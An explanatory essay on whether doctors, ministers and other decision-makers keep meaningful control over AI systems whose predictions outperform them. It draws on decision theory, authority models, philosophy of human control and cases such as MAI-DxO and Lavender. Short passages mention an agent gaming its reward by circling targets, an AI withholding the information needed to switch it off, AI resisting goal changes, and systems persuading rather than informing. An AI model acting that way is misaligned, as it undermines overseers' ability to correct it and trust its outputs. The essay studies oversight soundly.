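# Whether people keep meaningful control when AI predictions are highly accurate

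## The arrangement in which people decide and AI predicts

People now use AI in many decisions they used to make alone. The AI predicts how likely an outcome is or which answer is correct, while people choose the goals and make the final decision about what to do. For example, a bank can use AI to estimate whether a card payment is fraudulent, and a hospital can use it to estimate whether a mass on a scan is cancer. It is less clear whether people remain in control when the AI's predictions are much better than their own.

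A doctor in an emergency department has a patient with a fever. The cause may be flu or sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill, and the doctor has to decide now whether to start strong antibiotics. An AI system processes the patient's record and estimates a 25% chance of sepsis, but gives no advice on treatment. The doctor is the decision-maker, meaning the person who receives the prediction and holds final decision authority. This authority is the recognised right to accept, change or reject what the system proposes. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a paper on how people can keep meaningful control of AI systems, requires that people hold this right wherever the stakes are high. Under its requirements, AI may only support the decision, and when a physician disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion, the physician's correction has to take effect. A right of this kind is formal authority,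 and a person can have it without real authority, meaning effective control over the choice.

### Prediction and judgment

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, by the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), divides such a decision into prediction and judgment. Prediction is the use of known information to generate new information. Judgment has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech and refers to working out what each action would be worth in each situation that might arise. In symbols, the decision-maker picks an action x, the world is in some uncertain state θ, and the payoff is u(x, θ). A prediction narrows down θ but does not change u. Standard decision theory assumes that the decision-maker knows u from the start, whereas in this model the person has to work it out, which takes time and effort.

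Agrawal and colleagues' first example is card fraud. If a bank knows whether a payment is legitimate, it knows whether to approve it. If the bank is unsure, it also needs to know how bad it would be to turn away an honest customer or pay a thief. The same applies in radiology. Software might give a mass in the liver a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Someone still has to decide the value of doing a biopsy, and of doing nothing, in each of those three cases. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologist or someone later in the process should decide this.

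In their formal model, the decision-maker chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one whose payoff depends on the state. Suppose an AI system identifies the state perfectly, but nobody has worked out whether the risky action pays off in that state. The decision-maker then stays with the safe action, and the prediction adds nothing. If the person can work out the payoff, prediction becomes valuable, partly because they need to think through only the state that has come up. But for someone who judges quickly enough to have thought through both states anyway, prediction partly replaces judgment rather than raising its value. When the model has many states, however, each further state the machine can predict makes good judgment more valuable.

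This result favors the people who decide, but it rests partly on an assumption. Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can exercise judgment, arguing that, outside simple experiments in closed settings, AI had no way to infer what a person values. Their result also concerns the economic value of the person's contribution, which can be high without giving the person much control.

### A threshold for treating

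The same split gives the doctor a usable rule. Let p be the predicted probability of sepsis, b the benefit of treating a patient who needs it, and c the cost of treating a patient who does not. Both b and c are measured against not treating, which counts as zero. The expected value of treating is then

p × b − (1 − p) × c

and this is greater than zero exactly when

p > c / (c + b).

In Agrawal and colleagues' model, the decision-maker takes the risky action when μR + (1 − μ)r > S. The formula is the special case in which the probability μ that the action pays off is p, the good payoff R is b, the bad payoff r is −c, and the safe payoff S is 0.

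The threshold depends only on the ratio of b to c. One doctor thinks a needed course of antibiotics does nine times as much good as a needless course does harm, so her threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A colleague worries more about side effects and resistant bacteria and puts the ratio at 1.5, so his threshold is 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%. Both receive the prediction of 25%. With c set at 1, treatment is worth 0.25 × 9 − 0.75 = 1.5 to the first doctor, so she treats. It is worth 0.25 × 1.5 − 0.75 = −0.375 to the second, so he does not.

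The two doctors acted differently on the same prediction only because they value different things. Neither rejected the prediction or made a mistake about the facts. But their values lead to different decisions only when the prediction falls between their thresholds. At 5% neither doctor treats and at 80% both do, so the choice of threshold affects fewer decisions when predictions are close to 0% or 100%.

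### What "highly accurate" can mean

The rule depends on the system's predictions being calibrated. Among all the patients to whom the system assigns a 25% chance of sepsis, about a quarter should turn out to have it. If the true share were 5%, the first doctor would be treating patients whom, by her own values, she should not treat.

The more familiar measure is the share of answers that are correct, but a useless system can score high on it. If 5% of feverish patients have sepsis, a program that answers "no sepsis" for everyone is right 95% of the time and misses every case. Good calibration is not enough either, since a program that gives every patient a 5% chance of sepsis is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish one patient from another.

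A third comparison, between the system's accuracy and that of the person who receives its answer, matters most for the question of control. A system that is right 90% of the time can help a doctor who is right 60% of the time a lot, but it can do little for one who is right 95% of the time. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an economic study of how workers use AI recommendations, turns this comparison into a decision rule. A worker who cares only about being right, and whose confidence is well calibrated, should adopt the AI's answer whenever that confidence is below the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a doctor who is 80% sure of her own diagnosis should switch to the AI's, and one who is 95% sure should keep her own.

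A single accuracy figure is an average. Suppose a system assesses 1,000 patients. It is right 99% of the time for 900 of them and 60% of the time for the other 100, who have weakened immune systems. Overall, it gets 951 right, or about 95%. A doctor who is right 90% of the time in both groups gets 900 right. If she follows the system for every patient, she gains 81 correct answers in the large group and loses 30 in the small one. If she knew the system was less accurate for patients with weakened immune systems, she could rely on her own judgment for those 100, follow the system for the other 900, and get 981 right. But she could not learn this from the overall figure of 95%.

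The person deciding may also have relevant information that the system lacks, such as how the patient looked on arrival. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) covers this situation, in which the person and the model may know different things and the person makes the final decision. She then needs to know how well she is likely to do compared with the model. One remedy the paper describes is to use feedback from past outcomes to learn where each of them performs well. Another is to calibrate the system's probabilities against the person's confidence as well as against the data. Both require records of how earlier cases turned out, and a hospital may not have many for its rarest kinds of patient.

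### A current case: MAI-DxO

An AI system has diagnosed medical cases far more accurately than doctors on at least one kind of test. *Science* published Microsoft's study of the system, the Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), on 22 October 2026, and Microsoft AI announced it the same day in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians reached it 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

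The benchmark requires the doctor or AI system to gather the facts of each case, whereas older medical tests of AI mostly supplied a summary and a list of options. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same benchmark, describes the design. The benchmark turns 304 published cases into step-by-step encounters, each of which opens with a summary of two or three sentences. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests, or commit once to a final diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file and releases a finding only in response to a specific request. If the published case lacks a test result, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, because in pilot runs the reply "Not Available" had revealed which lines of inquiry were unproductive. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's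 replies flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

A second model, the Judge, scores the final answer against the published diagnosis on a five-point scale that physicians wrote. A score of four or more counts as correct because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. When physicians graded a sample, they mostly agreed with the Judge's scores, and when they disagreed, they usually found the scores too strict.

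The system outperforms doctors, but the size of its lead depends on the cases. Microsoft compared MAI-DxO with individual physicians working without specialist teams. The system led by 47 percentage points on the hard set, which KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes as "highly unusual and confusing medical dilemmas", and by 33 points on the emergency cases. In a different study, which Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) covers, an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases against 55% for physicians, a lead of 12 points. The two studies scored answers differently, so their results are only roughly comparable. Simulated cases also don't show how patients would fare. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's assessments of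 real patients with physicians' own.

The doctor with the feverish patient also could not use the scores in her threshold rule, because they measure the share of correct answers and not calibration.

The design also mixes prediction with judgment. In the 2025 version, one language model plays a panel of five doctors, one of whom is assigned to veto expensive tests that are unlikely to help. Deciding whether a test is worth its price means weighing payoffs, which Agrawal and colleagues call judgment. Microsoft's designers, with advice from physicians, made part of that decision before any doctor saw the case.

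### Two rival arguments about control

According to one argument, the doctor has lost control if her system is much more accurate than she is, even if she keeps the authority to make the final decision.

1. A person controls an outcome only if their own judgment makes a difference to it.
2. A reasonable person who receives predictions from a far better predictor follows them nearly every time.
3. So that person's own judgment makes almost no difference to the outcome.
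4. So that person has almost no control over it.

The second premise draws on the rule in *Barriers to AI Adoption* that a doctor would have to be more than 99% sure before overriding a system that is right 99% of the time. Microsoft's figures also give it some support. If both accuracy rates for the hard cases apply to the same set of patients, physicians can be right where MAI-DxO is wrong in at most 17% of cases, because MAI-DxO is wrong in only 17%. If they are right in all of those, the system must be right and the physician wrong in 64%, since the two accuracy rates differ by 47 points. So even in the best case for physicians, when exactly one of the two is right, it is the system about four times in five. For the emergency cases, the same calculation gives nearly three in four. That is a strong reason to follow the system when a doctor has no other clue, though it falls short of "nearly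 every time". The premise is about reasonable people, so it leaves aside automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without giving contrary evidence its due weight.

The first premise uses "judgment" more broadly than Agrawal and colleagues do. If the word means only the doctor's opinion about whether the patient has sepsis, then that opinion does stop affecting the decision when she follows the system. If it also includes her weighing of b against c, then her judgment determined the decision at 25%, where she treated and her colleague did not.

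The rival argument concludes that her control has grown.

1. Control over outcomes is the ability to get outcomes that match one's goals.
2. More accurate predictions improve that match.
3. The goals and the final decision stay with the person.
4. So more accurate predictions give the person more control.

The second premise holds for both doctors in a simple example. If each has 100 patients with a 25% chance of sepsis, the first doctor treats all 100 and, by her own values, gains 25 × 9 − 75 = 150. With perfect predictions she would treat only the 25 who are ill and gain 225. Her colleague treats nobody at 25% and gains nothing, but with perfect predictions he would gain 25 × 1.5 = 37.5 by his own values. Both doctors would do better, although they would now treat the same 25 patients.

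A defender of the first argument will object to the opening premise, which makes control a matter of getting what one wants. A child whose parents always guess her wishes correctly gets what she wants but controls very little. The reply is that the parents decide for the child, while the doctor decides for herself. This reply depends on the third premise, which is formally true of any doctor who can reject the system's answer but is harder to establish if she almost never has a good reason to reject it.

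## Formal authority and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how someone can have formal authority, the right to decide, without real authority, which is actual control over decisions. In its examples, shareholders elect a company's directors but have limited control over them, and a president controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions. Both can lose control while keeping all their rights, because other people know more than they do. A doctor who may reject an AI's answer but rarely has a reason to is in much the same position.

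### How an adviser comes to decide

The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who investigates and advises. They can carry out one project or none. All the projects look alike at the start, but each is worth one amount to the principal and another to the agent, who may prefer a project because it helps his career or takes less work. Doing nothing is worth zero to both. At least one project is so bad that neither of them would pick a project blindly.

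1. The holder and the adviser investigate separately. She learns what every project is worth with probability E, and he does with probability e. Otherwise they learn nothing.
2. An informed adviser recommends the project he likes best.
3. An informed holder carries out her own first choice, whatever he recommends.
4. An uninformed holder approves what an informed adviser recommends. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

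In the last step, it is sensible for the holder to approve the adviser's proposal. Let B be the value to her of her own first choice, and let α be the average share of B that she gets from the adviser's first choice. She knows too little to pick another project, and his proposal is better for her than doing nothing if α is above zero. So α measures how close their interests are. In a simple version of the model, only two projects are worth considering. One gives her B and the other gives her nothing, and α is the probability that she and the adviser want the same one.

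The adviser has real authority when he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. Leaving aside what her own investigation costs, the holder can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

Suppose the holder is a doctor with the right to decide every case, and the adviser is an AI system that recommends treatments. The doctor can work out the best treatment herself in 10% of cases (E = 0.1), and the system can find the one it ranks highest in 99% (e = 0.99). The system's recommendation then determines 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, or about 89%, of the choices. The doctor's own judgment determines 10%, and in the remaining 1% neither has enough information to act.

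If the system's pick is worth 95% of her best option (α = 0.95), she gets 0.1 + 0.891 × 0.95, or about 0.95 of the best possible value. If α is 0.5, she gets about 0.55. With no adviser she would get 0.10.

The system has the same real authority at both values of α, but the doctor gets nearly everything she wants at 0.95 and little more than half of it at 0.5. Losing real authority is therefore different from failing to get what one wants. At 0.95, one could argue that she has lost control because she no longer settles 89% of the choices, or that she has gained it because she receives 95% of the value. Both percentages can be high only because α is high. When α is low, each choice that the system settles also gives her much less than she would have had if she had known the answer herself. Yet even at 0.5 she does far better with the system than alone, so she has good reason to keep following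 it.

### What the right to decide is still worth

The doctor's gain from holding the formal right can be calculated from the same numbers. If the AI system held the right instead, it would choose whenever it was informed, and the doctor would choose only in the remaining 1% of cases. She would then get about 0.94 of the best value at α = 0.95 and 0.50 at α = 0.5. Keeping the right adds E × e × (1 − α) to this, which is 0.005 at α = 0.95 and 0.05 at α = 0.5. Aghion and Tirole point out that authority makes a difference only when both sides are informed, because otherwise the informed side decides, whoever has the right.

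This assumes that E stays at 0.1, but a doctor can choose how much to investigate. If she raised E to 0.2, she would gain about 0.006 at α = 0.95 and 0.05 at α = 0.5. Checking takes time, so the more accurate the system is and the closer its aims are to hers, the less reason she has to check. She can lose real authority through sensible decisions about how to spend her day. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency have a similar effect, and a doctor in a busy emergency department faces both.

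An uninformed holder of formal authority can sometimes still protect herself. Aghion and Tirole note in passing that their result depends on the payoffs. Suppose one of the projects the adviser might propose would do the holder real harm, and he can prove what a project is worth. She can then refuse to approve anything until he shows her that his proposal is not the harmful one. Similarly, a doctor who cannot tell which antibiotic is best can still insist on seeing the patient's allergy record before she gives the one the system recommends. That rules out one bad choice, though it doesn't help her find the best one. It also works only for what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the other person can verify, so it doesn't work when the system gives her only an estimate of 25%.

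### The model with an AI in it

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why α is usually below 1 even for an AI system, which has no career to advance. Designers give a system a reward function, which scores what it does, but they cannot foresee every situation the function must cover. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, it circled the targets that earned points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such gaps in reward functions as routine and largely unavoidable, much like the gaps in contracts between people.

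A gap can arise even without a design error, as with the two doctors who have different thresholds for treating sepsis. A system that recommends antibiotics above a 10% risk matches the first doctor's threshold. Her colleague, whose threshold is 40%, would do better to reject its advice for every patient whose risk is between 10% and 40%. If the system reported only the probability, he could apply his own threshold.

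Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also discuss a result from Aghion and Tirole's model, in which an adviser who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. The holder of formal authority can therefore sometimes gain by staying ignorant, because this commits her not to interfere. If an AI system behaves strategically, its conduct may likewise depend on what it expects people to know. A person with an off switch needs information about when to use it, and the system may have an incentive to withhold that information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this part of their analysis speculative, since in 2018 nobody knew whether AI systems that resist changes to their goals would appear.

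*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that can give the final decision either to a worker or to an AI. The AI always picks the organisation's best option when it finds it, but sometimes it finds nothing. The worker may notice things that the AI misses, such as an unusual street layout around construction work, but looking takes effort and his preferences may differ from the organisation's. If the AI decides, the worker's findings count only when the AI has found nothing, so he makes less effort and may "fall asleep at the wheel".

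The table below shows a worked example using Athey and colleagues' simple effort cost. The worker's first choice is worth 80% as much to the organisation as its own first choice, and the organisation's first choice is worth half as much to the worker as his own.

| Chance that the AI finds the best option | Organisation's value if the worker decides | Organisation's value if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|
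| No AI | 0.800 | – |
| 50% | 0.725 | 0.700 |
| 90% | 0.845 | 0.908 |
| 100% | 0.900 | 1.000 |

An AI that succeeds half the time leaves this organisation worse off than having no AI, because the worker reduces their effort by more than the AI makes up for. If the organisation uses this AI anyway, it should leave the decision with the worker. An organisation can therefore have reason to choose a less reliable AI than the best one available. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, which the organisation biases toward options that workers dislike so that workers put in more effort to avoid those options.

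In this model, the organisation gives the worker formal authority because it wants his effort. That reason disappears once the AI is good enough, and the organisation lets a perfect AI decide. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a gradual version, in which an organisation adjusts an AI's authority as it learns more about the AI. Anyone who wants people to keep the right to decide, even when AI is far more accurate, will need a reason other than motivating their effort.

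Liability also affects how much effort users make. *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022) studies a user who holds formal authority, receives an algorithm's prediction, and can then make an effort to work out what each action would be worth. If the manufacturer pays for all the harm, the user never makes that effort. If the user pays for all of it and overestimates the algorithm's accuracy, the manufacturer invests too little in quality. Splitting the cost between them can preserve the user's effort while limiting the loss of quality.

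In *AI as Strategist*, Gans (2025) asks how much formal authority an AI would need to guide a company. In his model, the AI either controls a decision or only makes a recommendation, which the manager in charge follows with probability ρ. The higher ρ is, the less the AI would gain from control. Gans illustrates this with a ρ of 0.85 for organising a supply chain, where data are plentiful, and 0.4 for entering a new market, where there are fewer data. He concludes that AI needs least formal authority where its analysis is strongest. Control adds most when there are enough data for the AI to be useful but too few for it to convince the managers. In a revised summary of the paper, Gans puts more weight on transparency, arguing that opaque AI systems need formal control while transparent ones can rely on influence.

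The numbers are Gans's own illustrations, and he says that he assumes the contrast between analytical machines and intuitive people. But if he is right, a company can't tell how much its AI decides by looking at who has the right to decide. An AI with no formal authority could settle up to 85% of the supply-chain decisions. The true share may be lower, because Gans uses ρ both for the chance that a manager follows the AI and for the chance that she would have reached the same view without it, and the AI gains real authority only if she follows it. Store managers do follow the AI in *AI as strategist* (2026), the version Gans wrote for managers. They adopt its stock forecasts because they can see that the forecasts perform well.

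### The minister and the patient

When a minister signs whatever her officials draft, it is hard to tell whether she has real authority or only formal authority. She may have too many papers to read. Or she may read them all and let small matters pass even when she disagrees, so that officials keep using their initiative. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this restraint from rubber-stamping, because a minister who holds back knows what she is giving up and can step in when a matter is important.

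Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) argue in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate a recommendation. This test does not depend on how often a minister refuses. The minister who reads her papers could pass it, and the overloaded one fails. Zheng and colleagues also warn that whoever selects the options can shape a decision without any right to approve it. Even a careful minister may therefore have less control than she thinks if her officials decide which options she sees.

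The patient who always follows a trusted doctor knows even less about the decisions she approves, but she can leave. This gives her control over who makes the choices rather than over the choices themselves. To use that control well, she has to find out whether the doctor's aims are close to hers, and even a little knowledge of her own can help her a lot. Suppose she can judge 10 out of 100 pieces of advice for herself. In the two-project version of the model, she and the doctor would disagree on about five of those ten if α were 0.5, but usually on none or one if it were 0.95. She could learn whom to trust while still following the doctor on the other 90.

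This works only if the ten cases are typical. A patient may be a good judge of painkillers but unable to judge chemotherapy. She also needs an alternative to switch to. A hospital can replace an AI system that serves it badly, but a doctor who works there may have to use whatever the hospital buys. Replacing the system also achieves little if its competitors have the same fault.

### A right that nobody uses

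Suppose the minister's officials want to submit 100 proposals but know that she would reject 30. They replace those 30 with proposals she prefers, and she signs all 100. Without her right to refuse, 30 of the outcomes would have been different. The political scientist Carl Friedrich, in *Man and His Government*, calls this the rule of anticipated reactions. Aghion and Tirole make the related point that counting how often a superior overrules subordinates is misleading unless one corrects for the proposals that subordinates never make. On this view, a right can give strong control even if it is never used. The outcomes respond to the minister's reasons, which is also part of what philosophers mean by meaningful human control.

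A sceptic can reply that the officials are in control and merely choose to be considerate, since the minister might never notice if they stopped caring what she thought. Whether anything besides goodwill restrains them depends on how much she knows. Suppose an official gains G by getting his own project past her, and loses F if she recognises it and refuses. If she recognises it with probability E, his average gain is (1 − E)G − EF, so the threat of refusal deters him only if F is more than (1 − E)/E times G. At E = 0.5, F only has to exceed G, but at E = 0.1 it has to be more than nine times as large. The sceptic can therefore be right about a minister who understands almost nothing she signs, and the opposing view can be right about one who understands a good part of it.

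With AI, the effect of a right to refuse also depends on whether anything in the system responds to the prospect of refusal. A sepsis model that gives the same estimate whoever reads it does not adjust to how a doctor might react. The doctor's right to reject the estimate can still influence the people who build and sell the model, if they expect to lose customers when doctors stop following it. But they would then have a reason to make its estimates acceptable to doctors, not necessarily correct, and this may even lead to a system that tailors its messages to persuade doctors.

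## Meaningful human control and its two conditions

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. One philosophical theory of it holds that people control machines when outcomes respond to their reasons, as they do for the minister whose officials anticipate her objections. The theory doesn't require a person to step in just before anything happens.

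*On Meaningful Human Control in High-Stakes Machine-Human Partnerships* (McCoy, Burkell and colleagues, 2019) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2001 article on future warfare. According to *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign group Article 36 used the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons, and a year later it was central to United Nations talks on the subject. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* credits Article 36 with making it a leading idea in the debate. The group wanted international law to require meaningful human control over each individual attack.

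An early attempt to define meaningful human control, on the website Just Security, lists three worries about autonomous weapons: nobody might be accountable for what the weapons did, people might offload the moral responsibility for killing, and the weapons might get out of control on the battlefield. A fighter pilot may already have only seconds to decide in combat, so a definition that required long deliberation would also rule out much ordinary warfare.

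Many governments supported the principle without agreeing on what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in a way that engineers and lawmakers could use. They argue that a person's presence is not enough for control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, for example, has too little information to control the process. Even a person whose actions affect the outcome may lack control if they cannot judge what the system can do.

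### Guidance control, tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that the kind of control that makes people morally responsible for their actions is guidance control, which requires responsiveness and ownership. Responsiveness means that the process behind an action would detect strong reasons to act differently and, in a good range of such cases, would lead to a different action. Ownership means that the person sees how her decisions affect the world and accepts that others may hold her responsible for them.

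A man with agoraphobia lacks responsiveness if he cannot leave his house even to rescue someone he sees outside. A victim of brainwashing lacks ownership. A woman who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because she knew how it worked and chose to rely on it. Responsiveness depends on how the process is disposed to behave, not on whether the person could have brought about the alternative herself.

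Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply these ideas to systems of people and machines. When a doctor uses a sepsis predictor, the system that leads to treatment includes the doctor, the software, the hospital's rules and the people who wrote them. Their version of responsiveness, called tracking, requires this whole system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. Their version of ownership, called tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

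The word "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. A system under meaningful control has to track the facts in this way, and also people's reasons for acting on them. Accuracy alone doesn't guarantee either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It classified new pictures correctly because most of the wolves stood in snow, but it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

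A sepsis predictor could have the same fault. Suppose doctors order a certain blood test when they are worried about a patient, and the predictor learns that patients who get the test usually have sepsis. It may be right nearly every time until the hospital starts giving the test to everyone. High accuracy is evidence of tracking only for the kinds of cases used to test the system.

Tracing can lead back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Similarly, a pilot may have to rely on an automatic system that avoids collisions in a fraction of a second. His responsibility includes checking before the flight, or having someone else check, whether the system will let him do what he ought to do. The system's designers have to make this check possible.

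### A doctor who always follows the prediction

Suppose the doctors at a hospital set a treatment threshold of 10% predicted risk of sepsis, and the hospital tells its staff to give antibiotics to every patient above it. The predictor is well calibrated, and one doctor follows the rule every time. She has no real authority over who gets antibiotics, but tracking can still hold because the outcomes respond to human reasons. If a patient were healthier, the predicted risk would be lower and she would not treat. If the hospital's doctors came to worry more about resistant bacteria, they could raise the threshold, and fewer patients would get the drugs.

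This undermines the argument that people lose control whenever their own judgment stops making a difference to each outcome. They may have used that judgment earlier, when they set the threshold. But the doctor on duty may not have been one of the people who set it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to come from designers, legislators or managers, so their theory can show that people control a system without showing that the decision-maker does.

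Tracing can fail in the same hospital, even though the doctor signs every prescription. Suppose the predictor is much less accurate for patients with weakened immune systems. Its developers know this but assume that doctors will watch for such patients. The doctor accepts responsibility for her prescriptions but has seen only the overall accuracy figure. Nobody both understands the weakness and accepts responsibility for the prescriptions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and call it a responsibility gap. The doctor's signature shows whom to blame, but it doesn't mean she knew about the weakness. Telling her about it would close the gap, as would making a medical director who knows about it responsible for checking the predictor.

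### Keeping a person at the point of decision

Other accounts of meaningful human control put more weight on what the person can do at the time. *Human-controllable AI* requires that people have the final say, understand how the system reaches its answers, and have an effective way to intervene. McCoy and colleagues say human involvement must be more than superficial or perfunctory. Some critics of autonomous weapons go further and want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject this as a general requirement, because control can work at a distance if both of their conditions hold.

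The doctor who always follows the prediction has the final say, and the hospital may let her intervene. On these stricter accounts, her control depends on understanding enough to notice when she should intervene. If she approves every prescription by habit, her involvement is perfunctory, even if the hospital as a whole meets both the tracking and tracing conditions.

McCoy and colleagues give reasons for and against human control. People can adapt to unusual cases that a system's designers did not consider. For example, an Australian debt-recovery program often overestimated the debts of people with irregular incomes. People also make different errors from machines, so a human check can catch some failures. But people may be more biased or less accurate than the system, and handing control back to them carries risks. If driverless cars coordinate to cross a junction at high speed, the possibility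 of a human taking over makes every car harder to predict.

The case for having a person present is strongest when nobody can check tracking in advance. Tracking concerns what a system would do in situations that may not have arisen yet, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system's responsiveness to be demonstrable. Where tests have not provided protection, a doctor provides some if she can recognise an unfamiliar case, but very little if she cannot, whatever rights she holds.

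### When the reasons do not settle the choice

Tracking also seems to assume that the relevant reasons point somewhere. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that they often don't:

1. To meet the tracking condition, a system must identify the relevant reasons, weigh them against each other and act on the result.
2. In many choices, the reasons make neither option better, and they don't make the options equally good either.
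3. More information or computing power cannot settle such a choice, because there is no best answer to find.
4. A system that recommends one option anyway must therefore rely on something else, such as weights that its designers made up.
5. So tracking gives no guidance on what the system should do in these cases, and the person who approves its recommendation may be unable to justify it fully.

For the second step, Kozlovski uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal. If they were, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would settle the choice, and for many people it would not.

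Kozlovski considers three existing proposals for making tracking work. One would have systems respond only to good reasons, and another would set moral limits on which reasons they consider. Neither helps when good reasons within those limits conflict. The third scores each reason by how closely it influences the system's behaviour, then ranks the reasons by score. Kozlovski objects that this may require a unit of measurement that does not exist. An officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages can negotiate or punish, and has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Software could score each of these considerations, but the scores would not show that one response was best.

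Another of his examples shows the trouble with tracing. An AI system recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B. If the reason given is A's age, the doctor can check that this is an acceptable reason and that nobody relied on an indefensible one. That may be enough to decide whether anyone deserves blame. But other factors favour B, so A's age alone doesn't explain why A should come first. Kozlovski adds that doctors may stop contesting recommendations when several options look reasonable, and so lose their sense that the decisions are their own.

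Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition of meaningful human control does not require a single best answer. They accept that people can disagree about which reasons are relevant, and that settling this is a moral question. A system can respond to reasons by rejecting every option they rule out and by changing its answer when they change. If two options remain, people can choose a rule for deciding between them and take responsibility for that rule. For example, a hospital could give a donor organ to whichever of two patients has waited longer.

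This reply shows that tracking is possible in such cases, but it gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the rule. If one company sets the rule for a thousand hospitals, the company settles choices that the doctors at each hospital might reasonably have made differently. Kozlovski mentions an alternative from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks that people can create a new reason to choose an option by committing themselves to it. A company's default would take that opportunity away from the doctors. The system could also make no recommendation when reasons conflict in this way, though Kozlovski notes that this would limit its use if such cases are common. A system that only predicts avoids much of the problem because it leaves the doctor to weigh the reasons.

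### Reasons that never reach the system

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, argue that control depends on how seriously people take what patients and clinicians know, because a system cannot respond to a reason that nobody can bring to it. Epistemic injustice means wronging someone as a knower, for instance by disbelieving a woman's report of pain out of a prejudice that women exaggerate.

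Pozzi and Santoni de Sio's main case is NarxCare, American software that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. Its full list of inputs is not public, but critics report that it includes criminal records and the distance a patient travels to a doctor or pharmacy. A patient who travels far may be collecting prescriptions from many doctors, or may live in the countryside. In one study they cite, 20% of the patients flagged for collecting prescriptions from many doctors had cancer. In another case, a woman with endometriosis had her pet's medication listed in her record. A hospital discharged her because of a high score, without giving her a chance to explain.

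Pozzi and Santoni de Sio identify three ways in which patients' reasons can get lost. Staff may treat patients only as sources of data and ignore what they say. Patients whom staff repeatedly dismiss may lose confidence in their ability to contribute. Others may be able to explain their situation but keep quiet because they expect nobody to listen. Clinicians formally decide whether to prescribe, but those who prescribe opioids despite a high score risk legal liability and even losing their licence, so they may follow the score to protect themselves even if they think it is wrong.

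The evidence for this argument is uneven. In a study of doctors who used such risk profiles, participants reported that they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying profiles, except for acute conditions they could verify. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio infer the loss of confidence and the self-censorship mostly from research on other settings. Some patients do hide opioid misuse, which is why doctors want a score. The argument allows doctors to doubt some patients, as long as a true explanation can change the decision, which it could not do for the woman with endometriosis. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio accept that this matters less in radiology, where the patient's own account may play a smaller part.

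### Lavender

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *'Lavender'* that the Israeli military had used an AI system of that name to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. He wrote that the army let officers adopt the system's lists without checking why it had picked someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One of his unnamed sources spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was male. *Lavender Unveiled* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes an officer as saying, "I had zero added value as a human." Ynetnews reports that the intelligence unit received approval to use the system widely after checking a random sample and finding the system 90% accurate.

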